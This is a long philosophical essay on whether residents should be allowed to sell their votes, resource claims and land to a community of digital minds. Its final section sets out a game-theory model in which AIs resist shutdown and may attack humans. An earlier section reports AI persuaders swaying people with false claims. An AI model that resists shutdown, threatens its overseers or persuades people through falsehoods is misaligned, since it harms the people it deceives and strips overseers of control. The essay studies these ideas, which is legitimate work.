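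He concedes this point too easily. If an election should count everyone's interests equally, vote sales defeat its purpose, because the buyer's interests count twice and the seller's may not count at all. A person can therefore oppose vote sales without accepting the republican view of citizenship. *The Double Bind Revisited* (2025) offers a more general defence of this sort, against the charge that liberals can object only to how a good is sold, not to what is sold. It condemns markets that undermine the distributions that democratic justice requires. Its main example is markets in women's bodies, which it says damage the social bases of women's self-respect, but democratic justice even more clearly requires an equal distribution of votes.

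### What each objection protects in the valley

The fairness objection has little force against the first offer if the residents are well fed and have other ways to live. It would be much stronger if wages had fallen below what a human needs, as Shulman and Bostrom think they could. People with no income would be selling their claim to food because they were already running out of it.

The order of the sales matters too. A resident who sells her claim to food and later loses the money will be desperate by the time someone makes another offer for her vote. A secure claim to food therefore helps keep the other two bargains fair, which is a good reason to protect it even if selling it is not degrading.

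The residents might also not understand what they were giving up. Sandel discusses the Baby M case, in which Mary Beth Whitehead agreed to bear a couple's child for pay and then wanted to keep the baby. New Jersey's highest court refused to enforce the contract. Opponents of such contracts argue that a woman can't know in advance how attached she will become to the child. The valley's residents likewise can't know what it is like to live for decades under a government they can't remove. A digital buyer that thinks thousands of times faster may have a much better idea of what their claims will be worth. Independent advice and a long trial period would help, and if the bargaining conditions were fair enough, the fairness objection would permit all three sales.

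The corruption objection applies mainly to selling the vote and to the part of the third offer that concerns jurisdiction. Its strength depends on why self-government matters. Sandel describes a modest republican view on which civic virtue is useful because it helps preserve a free society. If a digital government reliably left residents free to live as they chose, someone with this view might not regret the loss of their votes. On his more robust view, taking part in politics is itself part of a good human life because it develops judgment, compromise and responsibility. A resident who sold her vote would lose that part of a good life, however well the government treated her.

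The robust view is hard to restrict to humans. If digital minds have similar capacities, politics could be part of a good life for them too, and the valley would have a reason to give them votes, even though they would outnumber the residents.

Some land, such as a field farmed for profit, is an ordinary commodity, but a burial ground or a family home may matter in ways that no price captures. When the Canadian Mounties sold Disney the right to market their image for $2.5 million a year, a Toronto newspaper objected to the sale itself, not the price. Some residents would feel the same about the valley. That feeling gives them a reason to keep their own land, but much less reason to stop a neighbour from selling hers.

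The corruption objection is weakest for food, water and energy, because people buy them every day without degrading them. A sale might still corrupt the guarantee behind them. If neighbours have promised one another that nobody will go hungry, a resident who sells her part of that promise has turned their concern for her into an asset. This seems a little ungracious, but it is hard to see as a serious wrong.

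Sandel also thinks that great inequality can corrupt civic life before anyone sells anything. He quotes Rousseau's rule that no citizen should be rich enough to buy another or poor enough to have to sell himself. Paying the residents more would satisfy the second half of the rule but not the first, because the digital community would still be rich enough to buy every one of them.

### Whether payment is only a symbol

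In *Markets without Symbolic Limits*, Brennan and Jaworski (2015) reject what they call "semiotic" objections to markets, which hold that a market in some good communicates or symbolises the wrong attitude. They regard these as the most common objections to commodification.

They begin by claiming that the meaning of payment is a convention that differs between societies and can change. Sandel's own opening example supports them. Hill disliked being tipped, but Sandel mentions that Adam Smith wanted teachers' pay to depend on how many students they attracted and saw nothing insulting in that.

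Brennan and Jaworski then argue that conventions can do harm. Suppose that paying for kidneys would save many patients, and that the only objection is that payment shows disrespect for the body. Keeping the convention would mean letting those patients die for the sake of what a payment happens to symbolise. They conclude that people should change the convention instead of banning the market. In *Can't Buy Me Love*, a reply to them, Sparks (2017) describes their test as whether a market would improve the supply, access or quality of the good. *Markets without Limits*, a review of their later book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, explains that they accept regulation that protects third parties, prevents unjust exploitation or leads to a better distribution.

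Digital minds would make this argument much stronger when the good is energy. The losses from keeping a convention include what the buyer would have gained, and in the valley each refusal could leave 120 minds without power. If the buyers could get a thousand times as much from the same energy as the residents, almost no symbolic meaning would justify that loss. An objection based on what payment expresses would therefore be a poor way to protect the residents' claim to energy from such buyers.

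The argument works less well for votes. A market cannot increase the supply, because the valley has 10,000 votes however many are sold, and it would concentrate access in one buyer. Decisions might improve if the digital minds voted more wisely, but they could advise the residents instead. They need energy to live, but they need votes to get it only if the residents vote to deny it to them. The ban therefore does less harm. Sales would also harm a third party, the resident who refused to sell, and Brennan and Jaworski already count harm to third parties as a reason to regulate.

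Agmon also points out that even if Brennan and Jaworski are right about buying and selling, their conclusion doesn't apply to objections to transferring the good at all, even as a gift.

Layman (2016), in *Expressive Objections to Markets*, defends the corruption objection itself. He grants that the symbolism of markets is a convention and matters less than the benefits markets can bring. But he argues that the objection still holds, because some transactions involve a morally inappropriate attitude towards the good, whatever they symbolise. For example, a man who sells his friend's secrets treats the friendship badly even in a society where nobody minds.

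People who sell their votes may not all take such a stance. A resident might sell hers to pay for her daughter's treatment and still think self-government extremely important. Piper notices that Anderson uses "makes sense" both for attitudes that others can understand and for attitudes that there is good reason to have. Anyone who hears this mother's story can understand her choice. To show that she had no good reason for it, a critic would have to say what she owed her neighbours, and the wrong would then have more to do with them than with how she valued the vote.

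*Semiotic Limits to Markets Defended* argues instead that semiotic objections depend on the meanings of goods, not of markets. People could lose all distaste for money and still think that a vote is the wrong sort of thing to sell. But the meanings of goods also change, so the objection may still rest on a convention, now about votes rather than payment. The reply is stronger when a good's meaning follows from its function. A society could decide to treat tips as compliments, but it could not so easily decide that saleable votes still give each citizen an equal say, because after enough sales some citizens would have more say than others.

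Booth's *The Real Symbolic Limit of Markets* (2018) identifies a meaning of market exchange that may not depend on convention. As Jonker explains the proposal, a person who accepts a market price communicates that the good can be compared with what the price would buy. No change of custom could alter that. Jonker doubts that accepting the comparison could itself ground a semiotic objection. Even if it could, the comparison often seems harmless. A nurse who misses an election to work an extra shift has compared voting with a day's pay, but few people would say she has corrupted democracy. Booth may well have found a fixed meaning, but a critic of vote sales would still have to show that it is a bad one.

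### An absolute bar or a reason to weigh

Sandel says that the moral status of a good should be "one consideration among others" in deciding whether to ban its sale, since a ban can have moral and practical drawbacks of its own. He therefore doesn't claim that corruption settles what the law should be. *The Egalitarian Intuition*, Debra Satz's response to Sandel in Boston Review, also distinguishes between a poor way of valuing something and a reason to forbid it.

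Sandel is willing to weigh corruption against other considerations, as one of his cases shows. Thomas Hicks, a doctor in a small town in Georgia, sold about 200 babies between 1951 and 1965. Abortion was illegal, and he sometimes persuaded women seeking one to have the child instead. Sandel finds it hard to condemn him, because the good of placing an unwanted child with loving parents may have outweighed the wrong of the sale. If the good can outweigh the wrong in selling babies, it can surely do so in selling a claim to energy. If a sale kept 120 existing minds from shutting down, that good would far outweigh any corruption in it.

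Anderson cannot avoid this weighing by denying that all goods have a common measure. Without a common measure, we cannot say that the digital minds' gains outweigh the corruption of a vote, or that the corruption outweighs their gains. Her denial therefore undermines a simple calculation in favour of the sale, but it does not justify prohibiting the sale.

An absolute ban on vote sales would therefore need some further reason, and the combined effect of many sales may provide one. If a single resident sells her vote, the other 9,999 still govern themselves, and the damage may be too small to justify denying her $10 million. If nearly all of them sell, too few voters remain for the residents to govern themselves. Each resident can correctly say that her own sale makes little difference, so judging the sales one at a time could permit all of them. A law with no exceptions avoids this, and citizens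 can defend it by its overall effects, without believing that a vote is sacred or infinitely valuable. They would have to reconsider the law if human voters used their power to cut off a million digital minds, though the obvious remedy would be to give those minds legal protection, or votes of their own, instead of making them buy votes from the people who threatened them.

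## Satz: vulnerable sellers and equal standing

The mother who sells her vote to pay for her daughter's treatment may care about self-government as much as her neighbours do. The political philosopher Debra Satz would instead ask why she needed the money so badly, what she understood about the deal, and where it left her and everyone else afterwards. In *Noxious Markets* (2010), a chapter of her book on the moral limits of markets, Satz argues that such facts matter much more than the nature of the good in explaining why some markets are so much worse than others. On her account, a market in housing or credit could become more objectionable than a market in sex.

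### Four criteria

Satz calls a market noxious if it does very badly on one of four criteria, or badly on several. Two criteria concern people's condition when they come to trade (weak agency and vulnerability), and two concern the results (extreme harm to individuals and to society).

A person's agency is weak when she doesn't understand what she is selling or the consequences of the sale, or when someone else trades for her. Long contracts carry this risk because people are bad at predicting what they will want. Parents who send a child out to work are selling the child's time, and the child may get little in return. Similarly, a country that sells its rainforest's timber is trading on behalf of people not yet born, who may also get little from the sale.

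A seller is vulnerable when her circumstances would make her accept almost any terms. Satz gives the example of a desperately poor man who sells something at a fire-sale price. The sale may leave him better off, but nobody with a decent alternative would have taken the offer. Walzer's ban on desperate exchanges applies to many of the same cases, but Satz's criterion also protects buyers. A market can be noxious because few people supply something that others urgently need, or because one side needs it far more than the other.

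Satz bases her account of extreme harm to individuals on the economist Ravi Kanbur's suggestion that a market is extremely harmful if it leaves someone destitute. She adds Amartya Sen's distinction between welfare interests, which concern how well a person's life goes, and agency interests, which concern her part in deciding matters that affect her life. A benign dictator could meet all of someone's basic welfare interests and still give her no say. Satz counts a market as extremely harmful if it leaves a person below a basic minimum of either.

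For Satz, extreme harm to society is damage to the conditions people need to deal with one another as equals. Most of what is distinctive in her theory depends on this criterion, which is also the hardest to apply.

### Standing as equals

According to Satz, two people have equal standing when each sees the other as someone with claims of her own and each can press her own claims without the other's permission. Neither has to beg or accept being pushed around. Citizens of a democracy need more than this, because they also make laws together. Satz follows the British social theorist T. H. Marshall, who thought that equal citizenship requires political rights, civil rights such as the right to own property, and a decent minimum of economic welfare. Someone who can't read the ballot, for example, can make little use of the right to vote.

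Money can't always make up for what a person lacks. A large cheque at thirty will not make someone who never went to school a competent juror, even if she would rather have the cheque. Hicks (2013), in *Satz' Account of Noxious Markets*, quotes a harder case from a later chapter of Satz's book. A bonded labourer named Baldev bought his freedom with an inheritance but still placed little value on his ability to make decisions, a condition Satz calls servility. His case is a warning about the valley's residents, who would also come into a great deal of money, though they would start out as confident citizens and he had lived in bondage.

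Satz also looks at practices rather than single acts. One poor family may have good reason to put its children to work. When many families do it, adult wages fall until parents can hardly afford to keep a child at school. A ban on child labour stops these parents from sending their children to work but restores the option of schooling them, which they probably prefer.

Satz's most useful example for the valley is the Titanic. In the version she discusses, passengers could buy tickets with or without a guaranteed place in a lifeboat. People who believed the ship was unsinkable bought the cheaper ticket and drowned, so the market involved weak agency and extreme harm. Satz thinks nobody should be able to sign away a place in a lifeboat, even if every passenger is well informed and can easily afford the safer ticket. Otherwise, employers could require their staff to travel without one, and somebody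 would have to push anyone without a place out of the boats.

The point about employers is weaker than it looks. Staff who could easily afford the safer ticket could probably also refuse the demand or find another job, so the argument seems to reintroduce the vulnerability that the example removed. The lifeboat argument is better, because the sailor who has to keep a passenger out is in the same position however rich the passenger is. Satz's solution is to guarantee every passenger a place and let them buy whatever luxuries they like as well.

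### Corruption as a guide to law

In her reply to Sandel in Boston Review, Satz agrees that markets shape a society's culture and relationships, but she denies that concerns about corruption help a legislator much in deciding which markets to restrict. A few goods, such as friendship, disappear when someone tries to buy them. Otherwise people seem able to pay for a thing without changing how they value it. A believer can buy a Bible, and a paid carer can love the children she looks after. Paying a stranger to write a wedding toast may be tasteless, but people in a liberal society have a right to be crude.

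Satz looks instead at how a market affects supply and equality. She sees a strong initial case for allowing payment if it would greatly increase the supply of something people need. If the supply is fixed, another way of distributing the good may be better. In the valley, high prices might lead someone to build more solar panels, but they can't increase the number of votes.

Satz supports her view with a chain of kidney transplants that linked 60 people. Donors who did not match their own relatives gave kidneys to strangers, and their relatives received kidneys from others in return. This is commodification on Agmon's definition, since people exchanged one kidney for another, yet many who would ban kidney sales see nothing wrong with it. Satz infers that they object to inequality, because rich and poor patients had the same chance in the chain. Her example shows that few people object to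 exchange as such. But it also fits the corruption objection, whose defenders could answer that these donors acted out of love for a relative and that this motive makes the chain acceptable.

### Regulating a noxious market

A noxious market need not be banned. *Noxious Markets* recommends matching the remedy to the problem, with better information for weak agency and redistribution or a public alternative for vulnerability. A ban may also fail, as with heroin, which is easy to trade in secret and still has a large black market. Satz would prohibit a market outright mainly when it is incompatible with people's equal standing, as with votes, judicial offices and voluntary slavery. She gives no precise threshold for the other cases and accepts that reasonable people will weigh the criteria differently.

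Satz's concerns about kidney sales depend on how the market is designed. Pomona College's *Freedom, Markets, and Well-Being Fall 2022* (2022), a set of course notes, reproduces her chart comparing four schemes. For an ordinary market, she rates concern as high about weak agency, inequality and the options of people who don't want to sell. If the government is the only buyer and distributes kidneys by need, concern about inequality becomes low, but the other two stay high. If sellers give up the organ only after death, or if people swap donations as in the chain, only weak agency remains a high concern.

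Evidence from existing sellers suggests that Satz is right to worry about agency. In Stanford Magazine's *It is OK to sell your car or your home*, she describes a study of kidney sellers in India. Most had sold to get out of debt, many were still in debt five years later, and a majority would not recommend selling to others. *Why do people sell their kidneys?*, a review of interview studies, reports that none of the participants achieved financial freedom. These were poor people in badly regulated trades, so their regrets are weak evidence about sellers who receive $10 million and good advice.

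### What an offer does to people who refuse

An option to sell can hurt people who never use it. In parts of the Tamil countryside where many people sell kidneys, lenders treat kidneys as collateral, so a woman who wants to keep both of hers may find it harder to borrow. In *The Moral Limits of Markets*, Satz (2008) calls this harm to people who don't sell the strongest argument against kidney markets, because regulation does less to remedy it than to remedy inequality or weak agency.

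The law can add to the pressure. A person usually can't declare bankruptcy and keep a Ferrari, and owning one will count against her if she applies for means-tested benefits. Rippon, in *Imposing options on people in poverty* (2014), argues that if kidneys could be sold, courts, benefit offices and relatives could expect a poor person to sell a kidney before they help her. He thinks this harm is enough to justify a ban on kidney sales.

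Damgaard Thaysen and Sønderholm (2024), in *Organ Markets, Options, and an Over-Inclusiveness Objection*, reply that Rippon's argument would condemn far too many markets. They imagine Miguel, an unemployed man in Acapulco who could legally take farm work in California if the United States changed its immigration law. Two years of that work would carry a higher risk of death than the 1 in 3,000 they give for having a kidney removed. Once the job was legal, Miguel might lose his benefits for turning it down. Few people would say that the present law benefits him by keeping the job out of his reach. Damgaard Thaysen and Sønderholm conclude that the fault lies in means-testing. If they are right, the valley could forbid lenders and benefit offices to count an unsold vote or food claim as an asset, which would protect people who refuse to sell.

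A student's objection in Pomona College's *Freedom, Markets, and Well-being Fall 2017* (2017) goes further, arguing that only very poor people have to offer a kidney to get a loan, since anyone with a steady income can borrow without doing so. The harm to people who refuse would then be a symptom of poverty and would not occur in a community of millionaires.

Some pressure would probably remain even if the seller weren't poor. David Velleman describes pressure of this kind in *Against the Right to Die* (1992), where he argues that offering patients euthanasia can harm them even if they never make a mistake about whether to choose it. He draws on the economist Thomas Schelling and on the philosopher Gerald Dworkin's essay *Is more choice better than less?* Schelling observed that a union leader bargains better if his members haven't authorised him to accept a pay cut. In Dworkin's example,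 the night cashier in a shop is safer if he can't open the safe. If a robber knows that the cashier can open it, he has a reason to point a gun at him, and the cashier will then be right to open it and right to wish that he couldn't.

An offer also makes it impossible to keep something without choosing to keep it. Someone who isn't invited to a dinner can stay home without insulting anyone, but once she is invited she has to accept or refuse. Most people are likewise alive by default, and nobody asks them to explain it. Velleman fears that a patient who has the option of euthanasia will seem to be alive by choice, and that tired or indebted relatives may expect him to justify it. He might then reasonably choose to die, even though he would have been best off without the option. Asking him whether he wants the option doesn't help, because the question puts him under the same pressure.

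Options can also benefit people who don't use them. A post on a BMJ blog argues that the option of assisted dying is good even for people who don't want to die, since knowing it exists changes the character of the choices they have. A resident of the valley might likewise feel freer knowing she could sell and leave. Gerald Dworkin doesn't think his point about choice supports a general ban either. In *Organ sales and paternalism* (2014), he rejects Rippon's conclusion that the law should forbid organ sales.

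Once the digital community arrives, each resident who keeps her energy does so by choice rather than by default, and 120 digital minds can ask her why. Being rich makes the question harder to answer, because she could afford to heat her house some other way. But perhaps she should have to answer it. Velleman's patient owes nobody an excuse for being alive, whereas a resident whose spare energy would keep existing minds running may well owe them an explanation. A ban on sales would not change this, since the minds could still ask her to give the energy away.

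Her vote is different, because nobody has to shut down if she keeps it. Relatives who want a share of the $10 million could still make her life unpleasant. A ban would let her tell them truthfully that she can't sell, much as the cashier can tell a robber that he can't open the safe.

### A seller who is already rich

Suppose one resident had $50 million before the digital community made its offers. She understands the contracts, she has hired a lawyer with no stake in the outcome, and nobody is hurrying her. Her circumstances don't force her to sell anything, so no one can object to any of the three sales on the ground that she is vulnerable.

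The buyers may also be vulnerable. If the digital minds are about to run out of energy and the residents control the whole supply, the digital minds will be desperate to buy. By Satz's criterion, the market would then be noxious because of what the residents could charge. That is a reason to guarantee the digital minds some energy, but it doesn't support a ban meant to protect the residents.

The main remaining objection to letting a resident sell her claim to food, water and energy is that she might be harmed later, because the sale is permanent and her fortune may not last. Satz describes a famine in Bangladesh in which the price of rice rose beyond what the poor could pay. Richer households had tenants who paid them in rice, so they had enough to eat and a surplus to sell. A resident with $60 million could survive any ordinary rise in prices, but buyers that can sustain 120 minds on the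 energy of one human might bid prices up much further than human buyers ever have. If she became destitute, she might have to beg the digital community for food, and she would lose her equal standing as well as her comfort. The valley could prevent this without banning the trade by guaranteeing every resident a minimum that she can't sell, like the place in the lifeboat, and letting her sell anything above it.

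A resident who sold her vote would damage her agency interests immediately, even if the digital government treated her very well. The economist James Tobin remarked that any good second-year graduate student could prove that voluntary vote sales benefit both sides. Satz gives two reasons for banning them anyway. The first is that the poor would be far more likely to sell than the rich, so political power would pass to the rich. That would not happen if all the residents were rich, although power would still pass to a single, much richer buyer. The second is a republican view of voting, much like Sandel's, which applies equally to rich and poor sellers.

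It is less obvious that a rich seller would lose her equal standing. Few people would call a wealthy foreigner servile because she had lived in a country for thirty years without a vote, but she usually has a vote elsewhere and a country to return to. The resident would have neither, and if the government turned against her, she would depend on its goodwill or on neighbours who had kept their votes. How serious this is for the valley depends largely on how many others sell.

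None of the four criteria counts against the sale of her field if she has somewhere else to live, but they do count against the sale of jurisdiction, because other people live under the law she would be selling and her lawyer represents only her. Satz discusses a memo in which the economist Larry Summers argued that poor countries would gain from a trade in toxic waste. Daniel Hausman and Michael McPherson called this reasoning a "cheat", since a country can gain as a whole while the people who live beside the dump become much worse off. Similarly, selling the government of the valley could make the residents far richer on average, while the one who refused would lose the government she lived under. She and the residents' future children would have weak agency in that sale, however well the sellers understood it.

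### A buyer who argues better than people do

The rich resident's own agency may be less secure than it seems. Her knowledge and her lawyer protect her well against a human buyer, but a digital mind might out-argue her and her lawyer, and AI systems can already out-argue skilled people in text. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a human or an AI persuader, and then rated it again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes, and nobody told the participants which kind of persuader they had. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

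Compared with that group, ordinary online workers moved people's ratings by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, and the best tenth of the entrants in a persuasion tournament by 7.2. Fifty-six elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them by 8.3 points. The debaters had chosen the topics and spent about eight paid hours on research, and the best of them could win £1,000. The AI systems moved people by about 13 points. After practising against the AI that had beaten them, 43 of the debaters were still about 4 points behind. They matched it only when the researchers limited the AI to a debater's speed and message length.

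The AI seems to have won by writing more. Its replies averaged 294 words and came almost at once, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. The more checkable claims a persuader made, the more people tended to change their minds, and false claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones. Participants were largely unable to tell true claims from false ones. The AI's lead over human persuaders was only a little smaller among people who knew more about an issue beforehand (5.4 points) than among those who knew relatively little (7.0 points).

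In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence over the comparison group, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

Hackenburg and colleagues did not test whether an AI could talk anyone into selling a right. Participants lost nothing by changing an opinion about policy, and the donation could cost them £1 at most. They heard from one stranger, in text, with no adviser and no time to consult a friend. People may be much more careful about selling a permanent claim than about changing a rating on a screen. But the valley's buyers would have advantages that the AI in the experiments lacked, since they could talk to a resident for years and learn what mattered to her.

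Persuasion is not always a failure of agency. Ten million dollars is a good reason to consider selling something, and a buyer who explains the offer honestly does not wrong the resident. On Satz's criterion, the more troubling result is that people could not pick out the false claims, because a buyer could use this to mislead a seller who feels she has learned a great deal.

The researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. A resident who signed on the day of the conversation might no longer believe the arguments by the following summer, and she would not get her vote back. A long wait before a sale became final would therefore help. *An Even Fairer Exchange*, a proposal for paying kidney donors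 in England, suggests mandatory waiting periods for a similar purpose. The valley would also have to stop the buyer from talking to residents during the wait, because nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations sustain the effect.

An AI adviser could answer each of the buyer's claims, but the resident would have to trust whoever built the adviser. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that when both sides have the best systems, influence may shift to the companies that decide what those systems argue for. A resident who couldn't tell whether she had made up her own mind would do better to lease her energy claim for ten years than to sell it, since she could take it back if she regretted the deal. Leasing her vote would be riskier, because a digital majority could change the law requiring its return before the lease ended.

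## The case for letting people sell

Suppose a resident of the valley has taken independent advice, waited a year without hearing from the buyer, and still wants to sell. People who would let her sell think most objections to the sale are really objections to problems such as fraud, poverty or a bad contract. They ask what gives her neighbours the right to stop her if those problems are absent.

### For free and for money

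Brennan and Jaworski deny that payment is a disrespectful way to treat a good. In *If You May Do It for Free, You May Do It for Money*, a chapter of their book *Markets without Limits* (2016), they also defend the general principle that if you may have, use and dispose of something for free, then you may also buy and sell it, except in special circumstances. A critic who thinks a good should not be for sale therefore has to show that the sale itself causes or contributes to the wrong.

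Brennan and Jaworski deny that markets have inherent limits, meaning kinds of goods that people may own and give away but may not sell. They accept other limits on selling. Nobody may sell child pornography, because nobody may have it. A shopkeeper should not sell or give a baseball bat to a man who has just announced that he will beat his girlfriend to death with it, and someone who has promised not to sell his old cameras should keep his promise. They call these last two limits incidental, because the problem comes from the situation and not from the kind of good. They also accept that payment can make a bad practice worse, since a market in murder would probably produce more murders.

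The principle is compatible with strict regulation. Cato Unbound's *Reply to Barber* (2015), part of an exchange with the political theorist Benjamin Barber, describes an imaginary "Jason Barber", the genetically engineered child of Brennan and Barber, who accepts the principle but allows sales only in heavily regulated markets, under democratic oversight, in a just social democracy. In a later paper, *If you can do it for free, there’s some way to do it for money*, Brennan and Jaworski say their claim is that some realistic way of structuring a market makes the sale permissible. That is much weaker than the slogan sounds. Someone could accept it and still reject every offer the digital community has made, because a better-designed offer might be acceptable.

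In their example of a vote sale, the seller also gives up less than the valley resident would. Mary doesn't plan to vote, and her friend Natalie pays her $100 to vote for every Democrat on the ballot. Brennan and Jaworski think Mary may take the money if she could permissibly have voted that way unpaid. But Mary still casts the ballot herself and can vote as she likes next time, whereas the resident would give up her vote permanently. It is far from clear that she may do that even as a gift. We can't use the principle to settle this, because it applies only once we know what she may do for free. Brennan and Jaworski are similarly unsure whether a person may choose to become someone's slave for life. They insist only that if it is wrong, the $1 million he is paid is not what makes it wrong.

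The principle most clearly supports selling a field, which the resident could certainly give to her niece. It gives some support to selling her claim to food and energy, though she would give up much less by giving away this winter's fuel than by giving away the guarantee of fuel every winter.

Agmon points out that this principle does not answer objections to alienation, and it does not answer objections to marketization either. He gives the example of judges, who receive a salary but may not choose whom to serve. A judge who heard only her friends' cases would be doing wrong even if she charged them nothing. Similarly, someone might think that authority over the valley should not go to whomever its landowners prefer, whether that is the highest bidder or a nephew.

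The principle also compares one paid act with the same act unpaid, but money mainly affects how many people act. Hardly anyone in the valley would give her vote to the digital community for free, but 9,999 people might do so for $10 million. Brennan and Jaworski could reply that 9,999 gifts would do just as much damage, so the problem is the number of votes transferred, not the payment. That seems right, but a legislator who expects a few gifts and thousands of sales still has a good reason to ban the sales.

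James Stacey Taylor, who defended kidney sales in an earlier book, argues in *Markets with Limits* (2022) that this debate is misdirected. It focuses, he says, on a position almost nobody holds, that people may give certain goods away but must never buy or sell them. He blames academia, where he says scholars follow market norms and publish for reward when they should be trying to get things right.

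His explanation is hard to test, because philosophers were misreading one another long before anyone counted their publications, but his diagnosis is more convincing. Satz would regulate many noxious markets instead of banning them, and Sandel treats corruption as one consideration among others. Most people who oppose the sale of votes would also oppose giving them away. So Brennan and Jaworski could win their argument against inherent limits without showing that the valley should permit any vote sales.

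### A right its holder cannot give up

Another defence of selling starts from the idea that adults own themselves, so they have the final say over their bodies, their labour and their lives, and nobody may overrule them for their own good. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick thought a free society would even let a man sell himself into slavery.

Rights normally include the power to waive them. A homeowner's right to keep people out of her garden includes the power to invite them in. If the law removed that power, the right would start to look like a duty to be alone. Likewise, if a resident has to keep her claim to energy whether she wants it or not, other people have decided what her right is for.

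An entitlement she can't sell is only partly a duty, because she doesn't have to use it. In most democracies, a citizen who can't sell her vote can stay at home on election day, and a Titanic passenger with a guaranteed place could refuse to get into the lifeboat. The law makes her keep the option, but keeping it costs her $10 million, and she may care very little about it.

Joel Feinberg, in *Voluntary Euthanasia and the Inalienable Right to Life* (1978), distinguished waiving a right, which means choosing not to insist on it while still having it, from relinquishing it, which means giving it up entirely. He used the distinction to argue that a person could have an inalienable right to life and still choose to die, since that choice is a way of exercising the right.

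Much of what an anti-paternalist wants for the residents requires only that they be able to waive their entitlements for a time. A resident could skip an election, let the digital minds use her energy this winter, or lease them her field for ten years. In each case she could decide differently later, but a buyout would take that later decision away from her. John Stuart Mill gave a related reason for refusing to enforce slavery contracts in *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that we respect a person's choices for the sake of his liberty, and that a man who sells himself gives up that liberty.

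Mill's argument concerns a man who gives up nearly all his future choices, whereas a resident who sold her energy claim for $10 million would probably have more choices than before. People also make permanent decisions all the time, such as having children, donating a kidney or being sterilised, and a law that allowed only reversible choices would treat adults like children. Permanence can therefore justify a waiting period, but not a ban by itself. It also matters what else the seller loses if the sale turns out to be a mistake. Someone who regrets selling her field can buy another, but someone who regrets selling her claim to food may do so because she has no money left to buy any.

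Her vote raises a different problem, because it gives her some power over other people. The digital community would want to receive residents' votes, not just pay them to stop voting. Otherwise, after 9,999 sales, the community would have spent almost $100 billion and the one resident who refused would hold all the voting power in the valley. Self-ownership gives a resident authority over her own life but not over her neighbours' lives, so she can't sell authority over them to anyone. Her neighbours can stop the transfer to protect themselves, without claiming to know what is good for her.

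### A resident who loses $8 million

A welfare economist would begin with the losses from a ban. Suppose a resident would accept no less than $2 million for her land, and the digital community offers $10 million. By her own reckoning, the sale would make her $8 million better off, and the buyers must expect to gain too or they would not have made the offer. A ban prevents both gains. If all 10,000 residents were in her position, it would deprive them of $80 billion in total.

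Someone should be accountable to her for that loss. If the ban is meant to protect her from a mistake, the people who voted for it have to explain why they understand her interests better than she does after a year of advice. Her neighbours have at least some reason to compensate her if the ban is meant to protect them, because she is losing $8 million for their benefit.

The economist might test how much the neighbours care by asking what they would pay. Suppose 100 of them would each give $50,000 to keep digital buyers from getting her land. Their $5 million total is less than the $8 million she would lose by refusing, so on this test she should sell. But how much people will pay depends on how much money they have. The digital community can outbid 100 neighbours partly because it is much richer, and the test can't distinguish the effect of its wealth on the bid from the effect of its need.

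The $10 million also pays for both the land and a share of the government. Suppose the community would pay only $7 million for the land alone. A ban on selling jurisdiction would then cost the resident $3 million, but she would still gain $5 million by selling her field. Her complaint about the $3 million is weak, since it is the price of authority over her neighbours, which was never hers to sell. Forbidding the sale of the field as well would cost her the other $5 million and needs a separate justification, which dislike of the buyers' wealth doesn't provide.

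Economists' standard response to that dislike is to redistribute wealth and leave the trades alone. A basic theorem of welfare economics holds that, under idealised conditions, a society can reach any efficient distribution by moving wealth around at the start and then letting people trade. Stopping a poor woman from selling something leaves her as poor as she was and takes away the best offer she had. In *Why the Legal System Is Less Efficient than the Income Tax in Redistributing Income* (1994), Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell argue that a legal rule that shifts money from rich to poor discourages work, just as a tax does, and also distorts the activity it governs.

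A $30 billion tax on the digital community, a tenth of what it would spend on the full buyout, would give every resident of the valley $3 million before anyone sold anything. Residents could then turn down the offers and still live comfortably, so it would be much harder to describe those who still wanted to sell as victims.

But if the residents have already sold their votes and their government, the digital community decides whether to impose the tax on itself, and it may lose interest after the first year. Anyone who relies on redistribution to make the other sales fair therefore has a reason to oppose selling the power to redistribute.

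The claim that both sides gain also leaves out everyone else. In Cato Unbound's *Free Markets Aren’t* (2015), Barber accuses Brennan and Jaworski of ignoring power, inequality and the social costs of sales. Money can easily make up for some of these costs. If 9,999 residents sell their energy claims and the digital community's demand drives up the price, the one resident who refused will pay more for any energy beyond her guaranteed share. Economists don't usually count a price rise as a loss to society, because the sellers gain what the buyers lose, but she is still poorer. A 1% levy on those sales would raise almost $1 billion, which should cover her extra energy costs but would not restore the government she shared with her neighbours.

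### The trade-for-peace game

The arguments so far concern what the seller gains. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that trade could keep humans and powerful AI systems from trying to destroy each other, which would matter even to people who have nothing to sell. Their argument depends only on how the AIs behave, so it applies whether or not AIs have any welfare.

Salib and Goldstein consider AIs that are roughly as capable as humans and have goals that humans don't share. Under present law such an AI is property, and its owner has a strong reason to shut it down and replace it with a more useful one. The AI has a reason to prevent this, and its owner can expect help from the police and perhaps the army. Salib and Goldstein model the two sides as players in a game, where each can attack the other or leave it alone. The payoffs in the game are only illustrative.

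| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AIs leave humans alone** | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If humans leave them alone, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Attacking is better for them in either case, and the same is true for humans. So both sides attack and get 1,000 each, though they could have had 3,000 each by holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best move leaves both worse off than if they had cooperated.

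A peace treaty won't solve the problem, because no court would be left to punish whoever broke it. A right not to be deleted probably won't solve it either. It benefits AIs only by making humans worse off, so AIs have little reason to trust that it will last. Even if they trusted it, it might not work. Suppose a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000. To make obedience as good for the AIs as rebellion, humans would have to give up 1,000 of that, leaving them with 2,999. They would do better to leave the AIs alone and get 3,000, but then the AIs would be tempted to attack.

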